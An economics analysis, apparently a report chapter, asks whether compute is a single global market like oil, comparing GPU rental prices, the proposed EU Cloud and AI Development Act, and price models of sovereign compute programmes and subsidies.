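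Weiner (1991), in *Is the World Oil Market "One Great Pool"?*, ran what he called the first systematic test of whether the oil market is global. He compared how the spot and contract prices that importers paid adjusted in different regions. Prices were much more regional than he had expected, perhaps because sellers could charge some regions more than others. This mattered for government emergency reserves, because a country that releases oil in a regional market lowers its own price and shares less of the benefit with other importers.

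Adelman (1992), in *Is the World Oil Market 'One Great Pool'?*, replied that Weiner's argument was circular. As Rodriguez and Williams summarise it, Weiner defined a regional market as one with little trade in particular crudes between regions, and then found little trade. They added that Mexican crude need not cross the Atlantic to close a price gap if a similar crude can. Moving a barrel of Mexico's Isthmus crude from northern Europe to the United States cost about $1.15, or 4% of its average US price of $28.90, so a 5% rise in the US price should have been enough to attract tankers. In their own test, monthly spot prices of the main benchmark crudes from 1982 to 1992 were cointegrated, which supported Adelman.

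In his reply, *The World Oil Market is not "One Great Pool"*, Weiner (1993) accepted that the market was unified in the long run, since refineries can adapt and shipowners can add tankers. He argued that this was irrelevant in a crisis, when governments have at most a few months to respond and spare tankers and oil wells are already in use. He also distrusted the data. Many published spot prices were averages of dealers' quotes instead of completed deals, and dealers might quote one crude at a fixed discount to another, which would make the two prices move together even if the markets were not linked. Spot trading was also thin, with Dubai crude changing hands about once a week by one estimate.

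Weiner's favourite example was Mexico, which in early 1990 raised its discount for US buyers from $0.10 to $0.25 a barrel and cut its discount for Europeans from $0.20 to $0.10. He thought this made no sense in a single market. But the two prices ended up only $0.15 apart, far less than the $1.15 it cost to ship a barrel between the two regions, so the example passes the gap test. Even in a single market, a seller can favour some customers by less than the cost of arbitrage.

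Rodriguez and Williams argued in *The world oil market is one great pool* that the market was unified in the short run too, pointing to correlations of over 90% between monthly price changes in different crudes. Later studies mostly supported them. Gulen (1997), in *Regionalization in the World Crude Oil Market*, sorted fifteen crudes into three quality groups and found a unified market between 1980 and 1995. Gulen (1999), a follow-up with the same title, used weekly data and found that prices were more closely aligned when the market was tight than when it was weak. That counts somewhat against Weiner's view of crises, although the tight period in the data was an ordinary upswing rather than a crisis.

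Quality can divide a market as much as distance. Heavy crude oil yields more low-value fuel oil than light crude, and only refineries with expensive equipment can upgrade it. In *Closer to One Great Pool?*, Plante and Strickler (2021) found that price gaps between grades shrank markedly around 2008, and they attribute this partly to refineries' growing ability to process poor crude. As grades became better substitutes, the oil market became more unified without any change in shipping.

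Political rules can split a global market. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many Western countries stopped buying Russian oil, and the remaining trade moved largely to India and China. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, estimate that the discount on Russia's main export crude was $32 a barrel larger in March 2023 than in January 2022. They attribute nearly half of the increase to longer voyages and more expensive tankers, and the other $17 to India's stronger bargaining power, since Russia had few large buyers left. The $17 estimate comes from a calibrated model and is less certain, but it shows how a rule about who may trade can create a price gap that transport costs do not explain.

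### The spread in GPU prices

GPU rental prices vary much more than oil prices. The table lists several prices for an H100 in October and November 2026. The Vast.ai, Amazon and Azure prices come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Price of an H100 | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Vast.ai, a marketplace | 1.49 |
| Lium, median on-demand listing | 1.79 |
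| Index of completed rentals, from EconoTimes | 2.74 |
| Median reserved price, from Sarı | 3.26 |
| Median on-demand price, from Sarı | 3.92 |
| Amazon, prepaid block | 5.97 |
| Microsoft Azure | 6.98 |

Sarı found on-demand listings for the H200 from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Azure, about 6.6 times as much. A gap this large would be impossible in a coherent market if every listing offered the same thing, but the listings differ in several ways.

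Prices for the same chip also depend on how much the provider and the customer commit to the rental. Sarı compared spot rentals, which the provider may interrupt, with on-demand rentals of the same chip from the same provider. In November, the typical spot discount was 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100. This discount reflects a difference in quality between two products, so it does not show that the market is divided. The median reserved H100 cost 17% less than the median on-demand one, but the two medians cover different sets of providers, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the commitment.

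Network quality matters mainly for training. SemiAnalysis grades rental clusters by reliability, networking and storage. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) uses SemiAnalysis's figures to argue against strict European rules. At the same hourly price, a large training run costs about 15% more on a cluster in the third-best grade, Silver, than on one in the second-best, Gold. Failures and slow restarts waste some of the paid hours. For a service that only answers users' queries, the difference is under 1%.

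By the same measure, training on the hyperscalers costs about 10% more than on a Gold cluster at equal prices. Customers should therefore want a discount, yet Amazon and Azure charge the highest prices in the table. Customers must be paying the premium for something else, such as security, support or the convenience of working where their data already is. Part of it may exist because customers find it hard to leave.

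GPU-hours are also not a uniform product. *Agora* (2025), which proposes charging customers for the resources their work consumes, compares the terms of ten providers. Several already bill separately, by the second, for the GPU, CPU and memory, while others sell a fixed bundle. Rodriguez and Williams list bulk discounts and customers' credit risk among the reasons prices differ even in efficient markets, and both affect GPU deals.

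Price trackers give different figures partly because they measure different things. Sarı's headline figure is a median across providers, so a small firm with a few machines counts as much as Amazon. It uses posted prices, which SemiAnalysis says often change only after contract prices have moved. The index of completed rentals was 30% lower, probably because large customers negotiate and cheap marketplaces make many sales. Weiner's objection to dealers' quotes applies more strongly to posted GPU prices, which perhaps few customers pay.

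Prices of old and new chips have diverged. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Sarı's median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for pre-2020 chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise came from new models joining the newest group. Still, old and new chips seem to be poor substitutes, as light and heavy crude were before refineries improved.

### Prices that differ by place

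There is very little evidence on regional prices. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon charges the same $5.97 for a prepaid H100 in every region it lists, including Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. But one company's pricing policy does not show that arbitrage works. Amazon's price would be the same in Ohio and Oregon even if Ohio were full and Oregon half empty, and customers would discover the difference only when they tried to book.

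Electricity markets show how prices might vary by place. Under locational marginal pricing, the price at each point on the grid is the cost of supplying one more unit there. Suppose a power station in the north can generate for $30 a megawatt-hour and one in the south for $80, and a line can carry 100 megawatts south. While the south needs less than that, the northern station supplies both places and the price is $30 in each. Once the line is full, the next megawatt in the south has to come from the southern station, so the price rises to $80 there and stays at $30 in the north.

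Both places belong to one market throughout, and the $50 gap is the value of an extra megawatt of line capacity. The gap test therefore has to include that value in t. This makes the test easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away a price gap by claiming that some link is full. That claim needs separate evidence, such as measurements of the link's traffic.

*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (Pyltsov and Zeng, 2026) applies the method to AI. It simulates three 25-megawatt data centres on a small test grid, all running the language model Llama 3.1 70B on H100s. Customers in three regions send conversations, requests from AI agents and offline work that nobody is waiting for. Data can take at most 50 milliseconds to travel to the data centre and back for a conversation, and at most 100 for an agent's request. The nearest data centre is 10 milliseconds away and the others are 60 or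 120.

They then disrupt the data centre nearest to one region by disabling 60% of its GPUs, reducing its power supply to 10 megawatts or restricting the lines that feed it. The table gives prices in that region at the busiest hour, in dollars per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

| Event | Conversation | Agents | Offline work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
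| GPU failure | 0.400 | 0.235 | 0.262 |
| Power limit | 0.316 | 0.229 | 0.255 |
| Grid restriction | 0.270 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

Agents' requests and offline work move to the other two data centres, which soon fill up, and the price of this work then reflects the shortage of GPUs there. Conversations cannot move, because the other data centres are 10 milliseconds too far away, so their price depends on which of GPUs, power or grid capacity is scarce locally. The same chips can therefore be part of a wide market for agents' requests and offline work but a local market for conversations.

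The numbers are only illustrative, since the distances and the customers' bids are assumptions. The undisrupted price covers little more than electricity, and Pyltsov and Zeng note that this kind of price does not pay for the chips. The lowest posted price they use for conversations is $0.40, nearly 60 times the undisrupted $0.007. Actual compute prices mostly stay constant through the day, so in a local shortage customers are put on a waiting list or refused.

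### What limits arbitrage in compute

Traders can store and ship crude oil, but an unused GPU-hour is lost, and customers have to send their work and data to the machines. To profit from a price gap between two places, a trader has to rent machines in the cheaper one and find someone willing to use them there.

Some buyers resell compute. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided up their rented clusters and sublet the parts. Hyperscalers also sign long leases with neoclouds and resell the compute to AI labs, although they earn their share mainly by backing the deal with their creditworthiness.

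Private contracts are probably the largest obstacle to a single market. Weiner remarked that either side could easily cancel a crude oil contract if its price fell out of line with the competition. Large GPU contracts, by contrast, usually oblige the customer to pay for the whole term, so a customer who finds a cheaper provider in the second year still owes the original one. In early 2026 some customers renewed H100 leases at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before, although one-year rates had since fallen by more than 40% and partly recovered. Outsiders cannot see most of these prices, so a trader may not know that a price gap exists.

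Moving also takes engineering time. Tuning a large job to Amazon's network can take weeks or months, according to the SemiAnalysis figures that Barczentewicz cites, while the best neocloud networks need almost no tuning. Suppose a team needs 64 GPUs and could save $1 per GPU-hour by moving, but moving would take an engineer three weeks at $5,000 a week. On a one-week job, the team would save $10,752 and spend $15,000 on the move. On a one-year job, it would save about $561,000. Price gaps should therefore last longer for short rentals than for long ones.

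Laws on where customers may send their data affect only some customers, but those customers cannot move their computing abroad however large the price difference. A French hospital that has to keep its records in the EU cannot use a cheaper cluster in Texas. Foreign companies can still respond to high rental prices in France by building there. Chips are easy to ship, apart from those under export controls, and a neocloud planning a new cluster can choose the country where rents are highest. This adjustment takes years, as it does for the tankers and refineries in Weiner's account of the long run. A rule about the provider's nationality prevents it, because a foreign company's new data centre in France would not satisfy the rule.

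### The EU Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed such a rule on 3 June 2026. Under its Cloud and AI Development Act, every public body would assess the risk of each cloud service it buys and match it to one of four assurance levels. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* and *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, two lawyers' summaries of the proposal, describe the levels as follows.

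| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | Staff and operations in the EU, with safeguards against foreign access and sanctions |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship conditions for staff; the Commission may recognise some foreign providers |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU |

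The Commission expects about 70% of existing public-sector work to need only level 1, which the American hyperscalers can largely meet from their European data centres. It estimates that 1% of public services need level 4. The rest, somewhat under a third, falls between those levels, and the effect on the market depends mostly on how much of it ends up at level 3.

The proposal is not yet law, and the EU aims to adopt it in late 2027. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November, but it is not the Parliament's final position, according to the law firm Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The negotiators want one common standard because they fear that providers will otherwise choose whichever national label is easiest to get. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched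 by Rapporteurs*, the draft would also make private companies in critical sectors assess their essential activities and use level 2, 3 or 4 where necessary. The requirement would not cover the rest of a company's business.

In May, before the proposal appeared, Barczentewicz argued against any general preference for European-owned providers. He works for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that takes money from companies on both sides of such debates. He said European customers would bear most of the cost, because few European providers are good enough for the most demanding work. SemiAnalysis gave its top grade only to CoreWeave, and Nebius was the only EU company among the five rated Gold. Two other EU companies, Scaleway and Gcore, were rated Silver. Barczentewicz also argued that Europe could not quickly add more such providers, because shortages of advanced chips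 and memory would last until at least 2027 and large buyers had already booked most of the capacity.

He also thinks European ownership protects data less than its supporters suppose, citing a case in which a Canadian authority ordered the French company OVH to produce data it held in Europe. He would keep strict rules for genuinely sensitive public work and otherwise focus on faster permits, more power and pooled demand for capable providers in Europe.

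The European cloud companies had made the opposite case in March. In a joint letter organised by their trade association, CISPE, 25 chief executives asked for rules on ownership and "effective control", a share of public contracts reserved for European providers, and the exclusion of companies subject to foreign laws that reach into Europe, such as the US CLOUD Act. The companies would gain customers from these rules, but their worry about foreign control is still reasonable. It gained force nine days after the Commission's announcement, when a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended.

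Barczentewicz's strongest figures apply to work that the proposal barely touches. His 15% penalty is for large training runs, which a company such as Mistral might do but a ministry would not. Public bodies mostly run existing models. He puts the penalty for that at under 1% and accepts that European location rules may impose only a modest cost. His more serious point is that a public service at level 3 or 4 might lose access to the best American models altogether, and a good European data centre would not replace them.

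His argument about shortages may also no longer apply by the time the act takes effect, which would be late 2027 at the earliest. Rents on newer chips were already falling in November 2026. A rule that guarantees customers to European providers could help them finance clusters in the meantime, although the chips would still be American.

The oil embargo suggests how the rule would affect prices. Russia's remaining buyers gained bargaining power because Russia had few alternatives, and a strict European rule would similarly strengthen the few eligible sellers. Public bodies would then pay more than other customers for similar machines. The price gap could last as long as the rule did, since public bodies could not buy elsewhere and foreign suppliers could not enter the market. Because the proposal is limited mainly to public bodies, it would create a small protected market beside the main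 one. Extending level 3 to banks, hospitals and power companies would make that market considerably larger.

### The market before sovereign programmes grew

Most government programmes are recent, so 2024 and the first half of 2025 are the best period for judging how unified the market was without them. The fairest comparison available is SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year H100 contracts, because it holds the chip and the contract length constant. The table shows the width of the survey's price range in each period, as a share of its midpoint.

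| Period | Range, dollars per hour | Width as share of midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 15% |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 29% |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 30% |

In mid-2025 the range was narrow enough that differences in quality alone could explain it. If a Gold cluster was worth $2.10 an hour to a customer with a large training job, a Silver one was worth about $1.83, which is close to the bottom of the range. On this evidence the market for one-year contracts roughly passed the gap test. However, the survey excludes the highest and lowest quarters of answers and does not separate regions, so the range could miss a country where rents were much higher or lower than elsewhere.

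The range then doubled in width. Governments held only 1 or 2% of the world's compute, so their programmes are unlikely to have caused this. Fast-rising prices can explain part of the spread in early 2026, when deals signed a few weeks apart could differ by 15 to 20%, but not the spread in October 2025, when rents were at their lowest. Gulen found that oil prices diverged in weak markets, and something similar may have happened to H100 rents that autumn.

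The co-movement test needs prices of completed deals for the same chip and contract length in at least two regions, and nobody has published them. Without them, the most defensible judgement, which is close to Weiner's view of oil, is that compute behaves like one market over several years, because companies everywhere buy the same chips and can choose where to install them. Over a few months it behaves like several markets, divided more by contract and type of provider than by country. Training and offline work can cross borders fairly easily, but live services and sensitive records often have to stay close to their users.

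## How sovereign programmes change market prices and what they signal

A government that gives a university 1,000 GPUs leaves fewer for other customers to rent. But if the university had planned to rent GPUs itself, those customers also face less competition for the remaining GPUs. The effect on prices depends on which change is larger, and on whether anyone would have installed the chips without the government's money.

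### Four effects on rents

Sovereign programmes raise rents when governments order chips with little regard for price or take capacity out of the commercial market. They lower rents when subsidised users stop renting commercially or when public money pays for capacity that would not otherwise exist.

When chip prices rise, a government with a fixed budget buys fewer chips, but one that has promised a set number still buys that many. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. A ministry with $250 million could have bought 10,000 at the lower price and 6,250 at $40,000, but a ministry that had promised scientists 10,000 would have needed another $150 million. Nvidia largely sets its own prices and has long waiting lists, so orders like these probably lengthen neoclouds' waits more than they raise chip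 prices. Neoclouds then have fewer chips to rent out, and rents rise.

State orders may also keep growing. In NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then the finance chief, expected "sovereign AI" sales to grow over the long run at least as fast as the whole AI infrastructure market, because countries would spend on AI in proportion to their GDP. Such demand would depend more on national income than on GPU prices. The "sovereign AI" label also covers commercial clouds.

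How much capacity leaves the commercial market depends on who owns the machines. In India, private companies own them and can rent any GPUs that approved users aren't occupying to other customers. A state-owned supercomputer is unavailable to commercial customers even when idle.

A public programme adds to total computing capacity only if the government supplies whatever is holding up construction. Barczentewicz cites forecasts that AI chips will take 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. While chips are the bottleneck, a public cluster mostly uses chips that someone else would have installed. A government can add more capacity when the bottleneck is electricity, permits or finance. Because the bottleneck shifts quickly, the same programme could raise compute rental prices in one year and lower them in the next.

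### A model of the price effect

Suppose commercial providers can supply 100 million GPU-hours a month, and customers want 140 − 16P million at a price of P dollars per GPU-hour. The market price is then $2.50, because customers want exactly 100 million GPU-hours at that price.

The government then takes G units off the market and gives them to users it chooses. The displacement rate, d, is the share of this public compute that replaces compute its users would otherwise have bought commercially. If a laboratory receives 1,000 free GPU-hours and would have rented 300 of them, d is 0.3. When the price rises by $1, demand falls by b units (16 here) and commercial supply grows by s units.

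If ΔP is the change in price, commercial supply becomes 100 + sΔP − G and commercial demand becomes 100 − bΔP − dG. Setting them equal gives

ΔP = (1 − d)G / (b + s).

If the government reserves 5 units when supply cannot grow, and none of the users would otherwise have paid for compute, the price rises by 5 ÷ 16, or $0.31. If all of them would have paid, the market loses 5 units of both supply and demand, and the price does not change.

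If a share n of the public capacity would not exist without the programme, only (1 − n)G leaves the market, and the price change becomes (1 − n − d)G / (b + s). The price falls when n + d is greater than 1.

| What the government does | Displacement rate d | Supply response s | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | $2.50 |
| Reserves 5 existing units | 0 | 0 | $2.81 |
| Reserves 5 existing units | 0.5 | 0 | $2.66 |
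| Reserves 5 existing units | 1 | 0 | $2.50 |
| Reserves 5 existing units | 0 | 16 | $2.66 |
| Builds 5 new units | 0.5 | 0 | $2.34 |

Nobody knows the true values of b and s. In the example, a 10% price rise cuts demand by 4%. Customers may have been less sensitive to price than that during the shortage of early 2026, when SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" because AI tools were returning five to ten times their cost. If b were 8 instead of 16, reserving 5 units would raise the price by $0.63.

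Supply barely responds within a few months but does so substantially over a year or two. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026. Nvidia attributed the last $111 billion of that increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, and it expects $203 billion of the commitments to fall within its next fiscal year. A programme's effect on prices should therefore be strongest soon after it starts and fade as suppliers catch up.

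Sovereign programmes hold perhaps 1 or 2% of the world's operating AI compute. Setting G to 1 or 2 in the model, with no displacement and no new supply, raises the price by 6 to 13 cents. One-year H100 rents rose 65 cents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the middle half of answers to SemiAnalysis' March survey spanned 70 cents, so the modelled effect would be too small to detect within that spread.

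The effect could be larger because much of the world's compute is never for rent. If only a fifth were available to rent, programmes with 1% of the total would take the equivalent of 5% of the rental market, as in the table. But when rents rise, companies that own chips can also rent some out or rent fewer themselves. This would limit the rise in rents, so the true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

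### The displacement rate

No government seems to have published a displacement rate for its compute programme, but the demand curve above gives a starting point. At a 40% discount, the size of India's usual subsidy, customers would want 116 units instead of 100. They would have bought 100 of those units anyway, so the displacement rate d is 100 ÷ 116, or 86%. If compute were free, they would want 140 units and d would be 71%. Both figures assume that the programme's users resemble ordinary customers.

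Eligibility rules can move the rate far from these figures. A researcher with no budget displaces no commercial demand, while a start-up with venture funding and a training run already planned may displace as much as it receives. Government bodies, the largest group of users in India's pool, are harder to judge because some would have paid a commercial cloud company and others would have dropped the project.

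Panels that choose the users who value compute most will often choose people who would have paid for it. Such a programme barely moves the market price, but it mostly subsidises existing customers. A programme that finds users who would have gone without does more for access and also raises the price more. The UK's cloud credit pilot scores applicants on "additionality", which in effect selects for a low displacement rate. Unless it also adds capacity, a government cannot claim both that its programme reaches people the market leaves out and that it has no effect on commercial prices.

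### Vouchers

A voucher takes no machines off the market, but it can raise the price almost as much as a reservation. Suppose the government hands out vouchers worth $12.5 million a month, enough for 5 million GPU-hours at $2.50, to users who would otherwise buy nothing. Those users buy 12.5 ÷ P million hours, and the price settles where

140 − 16P + 12.5/P = 100,

which gives P = $2.78, compared with $2.81 when the government reserves the same capacity.

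When the price rises to $2.78, voucher holders can afford only 4.5 million GPU-hours, so they bear part of the shortage. With a reserved pool, users keep their full 5 million and commercial customers bear the whole shortage. Vouchers also leave unused capacity on the market, so if a research group's project starts three months late, others can rent the GPUs it would have used in the meantime.

Vouchers that cover only part of the bill preserve more of the market signal, because a company will spend more of its own money when it has better uses for the compute.

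### A higher price and a less informative one

A price that rises only because the government has reserved capacity still reflects real scarcity. At $2.81, customers correctly learn that less capacity is left for them, 95 units instead of 100, and providers learn that another unit would earn $2.81. Any large new buyer would have the same effect. Whether the reservation is worth the higher price depends on what the government's users do with the compute.

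The market price loses information when changes inside the public pool no longer affect it. Suppose researchers without budgets would want 10 − 2P units at price P if they had money, and the government gives them 5 units free. They would want 5 units at a price of $2.50, which is the shadow price of their pool, while commercial customers pay $2.81.

The researchers then find new uses for AI, and their demand rises to 14 − 2P. The shadow price of the pool rises to $4.50 and the queue gets longer, but the market price stays at $2.81. If the researchers had used their own money to buy from the same 100 units as everyone else, the price would have risen from $2.78 to $3.00. The higher price would have given providers a reason to build more and commercial customers a reason to release some GPUs. The longer queue gives them no such reason unless officials notice it and buy more capacity.

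Vouchers with a fixed budget only partly solve this. Researchers who need more compute cannot spend more than the voucher allows, so their new uses do not raise the price either. They still respond when the price changes for other reasons.

Moving some users into a public pool can also make prices in the remaining market more volatile. Students and small start-ups are likely to cut back sharply when rents rise, and subsidies take many of them out of the commercial market. If that reduced b from 16 to 12, losing 5 units to a power failure would raise the price by 42 cents instead of 31. Someone watching the price might then overestimate the size of the failure by a third.

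On-demand prices lose less information this way because providers seldom change them. When customers move to a public pool, the first effect is idle machines at the providers they leave. SemiAnalysis considers utilisation a better indicator than price of demand for on-demand machines, but few providers publish it.

### Evidence from other subsidised industries

Economists have studied displacement for decades in housing, where governments pay for homes that private builders might have built anyway. They call the lost private building crowding out. In the model, if all public capacity is new, each unit of it reduces private supply by d × s/(b + s) units. If supply cannot respond, displacement only lowers the price, but if supply responds strongly, the price hardly moves and private companies build less.

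*Do Low-Income Housing Subsidies Increase the Occupied Housing Stock?* compared American housing markets that had more and less subsidised housing. One subsidised home added only a third to a half of a home to the total, so crowding out was between a half and two-thirds. Because s/(b + s) is less than 1, the displacement rate must have been at least that high. Crowding out was greater in places with less unmet demand for subsidised homes. By analogy, a public cluster that opened in November 2026, when providers had unsold servers, would crowd out more than one that opened during the shortage in March.

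These estimates depend on the method used. Eriksen and Rosenthal (2010), in *Crowd out effects of place-based subsidized rental housing*, studied a tax credit that supported about a third of recent rental apartment construction in the United States. A simple comparison of places gave crowding out of 15%, but accounting for where developers choose to build gave 100%. Developers tend to use the credit where housing demand is growing, and private building grows there too, which hides the crowding out. Studies of compute would have the same problem, because governments have expanded their programmes while private compute was also booming.

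Public buyers who ignore price can raise it for everyone else, as the American market for medicines shows. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for each drug at a rate linked to its average private price, and its patients paid nothing themselves. *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement* (Duggan and Scott Morton, 2004) compared the 200 best-selling drugs in 1997 and 2002 and found that a drug's average price was about 10% higher when Medicaid's share of its sales was 10 percentage points higher. The published version estimates 7 to 10%.

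If a pill costs $1 to make and customers buy 3% fewer for every 1% rise in price, the maker earns most by charging $1.50. If a tenth of its sales go to people who do not respond to price, the best price rises 6% to about $1.59, and private patients pay that too.

A government that agreed to pay whatever a GPU price index showed would give large providers a reason to raise the prices that feed the index. India avoids this problem by paying the lowest bid instead of an average market price. Nvidia could also gain from state buyers who do not respond to price, although the shortage of chips has limited its sales more than price has.

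The closest test of public capacity against vouchers comes from a Mexican food programme. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, used an experiment that randomly assigned villages to receive boxes of food, cash of the same value, or nothing. Both kinds of aid raised demand by making households better off, but only the boxes added to the village's food supply. Prices fell 4% with the boxes and rose very slightly with cash.

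Trucks brought the food from outside the village, so the result applies to compute only where new supply also comes from outside the market. A country whose users cannot easily rent abroad is like the village, and a public cluster of imported GPUs should lower rents there. The world as a whole has no outside supply of chips. If buyers everywhere compete for the same Nvidia output, a cluster in Jülich takes chips that would have gone to other places, where rents rise slightly.

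### Ornn's comparison with oil, rare earths and gas

Ornn Compute's *On Sovereign Compute* makes the broadest case that governments are changing the compute market. It argues that once states treat a commodity as a matter of sovereignty, they stockpile it, restrict trade in it and break up its market. Prices become so volatile that buyers and sellers need public benchmarks and contracts to hedge their risk. Ornn thinks compute is following the same path as oil, rare earths and liquefied natural gas. It says sovereign policies are already "fragmenting the global market" and that prices increasingly differ between jurisdictions, but it gives no prices by country.

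Ornn sells GPU price indices, and a footnote to the essay promotes them, so it would profit if readers accepted the conclusion. The essay also groups very different policies together. Subsidies for chip factories add to future supply, while national GPU pools move existing capacity between users. Export controls split the market because they restrict who may buy. A January 2026 US policy let Nvidia sell limited numbers of H200s to China for a 25% fee. A month later, Nvidia had earned nothing from those sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in. This is much better evidence of fragmentation than anything India or the UK has done with GPU-hours.

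The history of oil supports Ornn's account of volatility better than its account of fragmentation. Before 1973 a few large companies priced oil through private long-term contracts, as AI companies price most compute now. The Arab embargo that year roughly quadrupled the price, and within a decade traders in New York could buy oil futures. But most later tests found that the oil market of the 1980s and 1990s was unified, so state intervention did not divide it permanently. The 1973 shock also came from sellers who cut supply, whereas sovereign compute programmes are mostly buyers. Oil-producing states had power over the market because oil is found only in certain places, whereas a country can install GPUs wherever it has electricity, a difference that *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* also points out.

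Rare earths are a closer analogy for the chip supply chain. China produced about 97% of them in 2010, when it restricted exports during a dispute with Japan, and some prices rose tenfold or more within months. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, so a blockade of Taiwan could do similar damage. That danger comes from the concentration of chipmaking and would exist without sovereign compute programmes. Ornn also says benchmarks and hedging contracts always follow, but the responses it lists for rare earths are stockpiles and new mines.

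The gas market most resembles the compute market in its contracts. For decades producers sold liquefied gas under private 20-year agreements, often at prices linked to oil. Ornn attributes the later growth of open trading and regional benchmarks to new American supply and to buyers who wanted more flexible terms. Plentiful supply opened that market, with little help from government intervention. If compute follows gas, the fall in compute rents in November 2026 will do more than any sovereign programme to make prices public, because providers with unsold servers have to offer shorter contracts and compete openly.

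The larger weakness in all three comparisons is that nobody can store compute. A trader who expects oil prices to rise can buy oil now and store it, which raises today's price and lowers next year's. A government's emergency oil reserve works the same way. Keeping 10,000 GPUs idle for a year as a reserve, by contrast, would waste 87.6 million GPU-hours, worth $219 million at $2.50 each. A government can avoid that waste by letting researchers use the GPUs in normal times, but taking them back in an emergency only moves compute from one user to another.

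Governments can stockpile the chips themselves, and the 2023 shortage led to some speculative hoarding, according to *AI Token Futures Market*. Chips make a poor reserve because a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months. The one-year rent on an H100 fell 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, and a hoarder would have earned no rent during that time.

Electricity is a better comparison than oil because, like compute, it is costly to store, and its price can change by the hour. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* (2026) suggests that the price of running AI models could start to rise and fall through the day, as wholesale electricity prices do. The comparison supports one part of Ornn's argument. Without stocks to cushion a shock, a sudden state purchase or an export ban should move compute prices more sharply than oil prices.

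### The scale of private contracts

Private buyers purchase far more compute than governments do. A single 100-megawatt offtake covers about 48,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, which is roughly as much as the five sovereign programmes counted earlier combined. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, about twice the roughly $30 billion that Nvidia earned from sovereign AI in its entire 2026 fiscal year. Large private buyers can also be as insensitive to price as governments. Barczentewicz says that the companies behind the most advanced models are currently willing to pay almost any price for compute, and that smaller buyers, public or private, have to accept the resulting price.

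An offtake still affects prices differently from a free allocation. An AI lab that signs for five years has compared the price with what it expects to earn, and its demand has already pushed up the rate that the next customer pays. Its displacement rate in the model is 1. After signing, the lab stops responding to price changes for most of its compute, though it can sublet what it does not need. The market therefore gets price information from an offtake only once, at signing, and outsiders rarely see what the lab paid, whereas free public compute never has a price.

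Public programmes can also publish prices that private deals keep secret. India's portal lists a rate for each type of chip, which few private providers do for contracts. But its H100 rate in March 2026 was a tenth below the bid that won the tender in January 2025, even though one-year rents elsewhere had just risen sharply. The published rate was accurate, but it did not reflect the shortage. The European Commission's sovereign-cloud tender is less useful as a guide to compute prices. It covers managed services, in which the provider also looks after servers, storage and operating systems, and the Commission graded bidders on legal and operational independence, so the winning prices cannot easily be converted into a price per GPU-hour.

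Programmes that are small worldwide can be large in one region. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), the EU's five planned gigafactories would each hold at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. Together they would hold 1 to 2% of the compute that Epoch AI's projections imply for the world at the end of 2026. Europe has about 5% of the world total, so the same chips would equal 20 to 40% of its current compute. If ownership rules kept European customers from renting elsewhere, adding 20 units for every 100 would cut the model's price by $0.63, assuming a displacement rate of one half and no response from private suppliers.

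Some private suppliers would probably respond by cancelling expansions. Slides from an event at AK Wien, the Vienna chamber of labour, describe private European compute providers as worse placed than the EU's public AI factories, because they have to replace ageing hardware and find customers on market terms without the implicit guarantee of demand that a state can give. A paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, looks at 19 such companies and warns that public money may go to the wrong kind of machine. Governments have favoured clusters designed to train large models, while demand is moving towards running existing ones. A private company that made this mistake would see its rents fall, but a public cluster that charges nothing could stay busy for years before anyone noticed the problem.

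## What compute prices can and cannot forecast

Investors, AI companies and governments use GPU rents to gauge how scarce compute will be in a year or two. A lender wants to know what a neocloud's chips will earn in year four, and a ministry planning a cluster for 2029 wants to know whether renting would be cheaper. Today's rents provide only part of the information they need. Several US exchanges want to provide more by listing compute futures, which pay out based on an index of future rental prices, but a regulator's review has delayed the largest of these plans.

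### From an index to a forecast

A rental index gives the current price of compute. Extending its past trend leaves out what buyers and sellers expect to happen next. A forward curve reflects those expectations, because it lists the prices at which people would agree today to rent compute in each later month.

Existing contracts already imply a rough forward price. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a GB300 rents for $6.75 an hour in its first year on a one-year contract and for about $4.00 on a fixed six-year one. Ignoring interest, six years at $4.00 earn the same as one year at $6.75 and five at $3.45:

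(6 × 4.00 − 6.75) ÷ 5 = $3.45.

Together, the two prices imply that rents will roughly halve after the first year. But a six-year customer also makes the neocloud's loan cheaper, so the neocloud accepts less than it expects to earn on the open market. It probably expects rents above $3.45 in later years.

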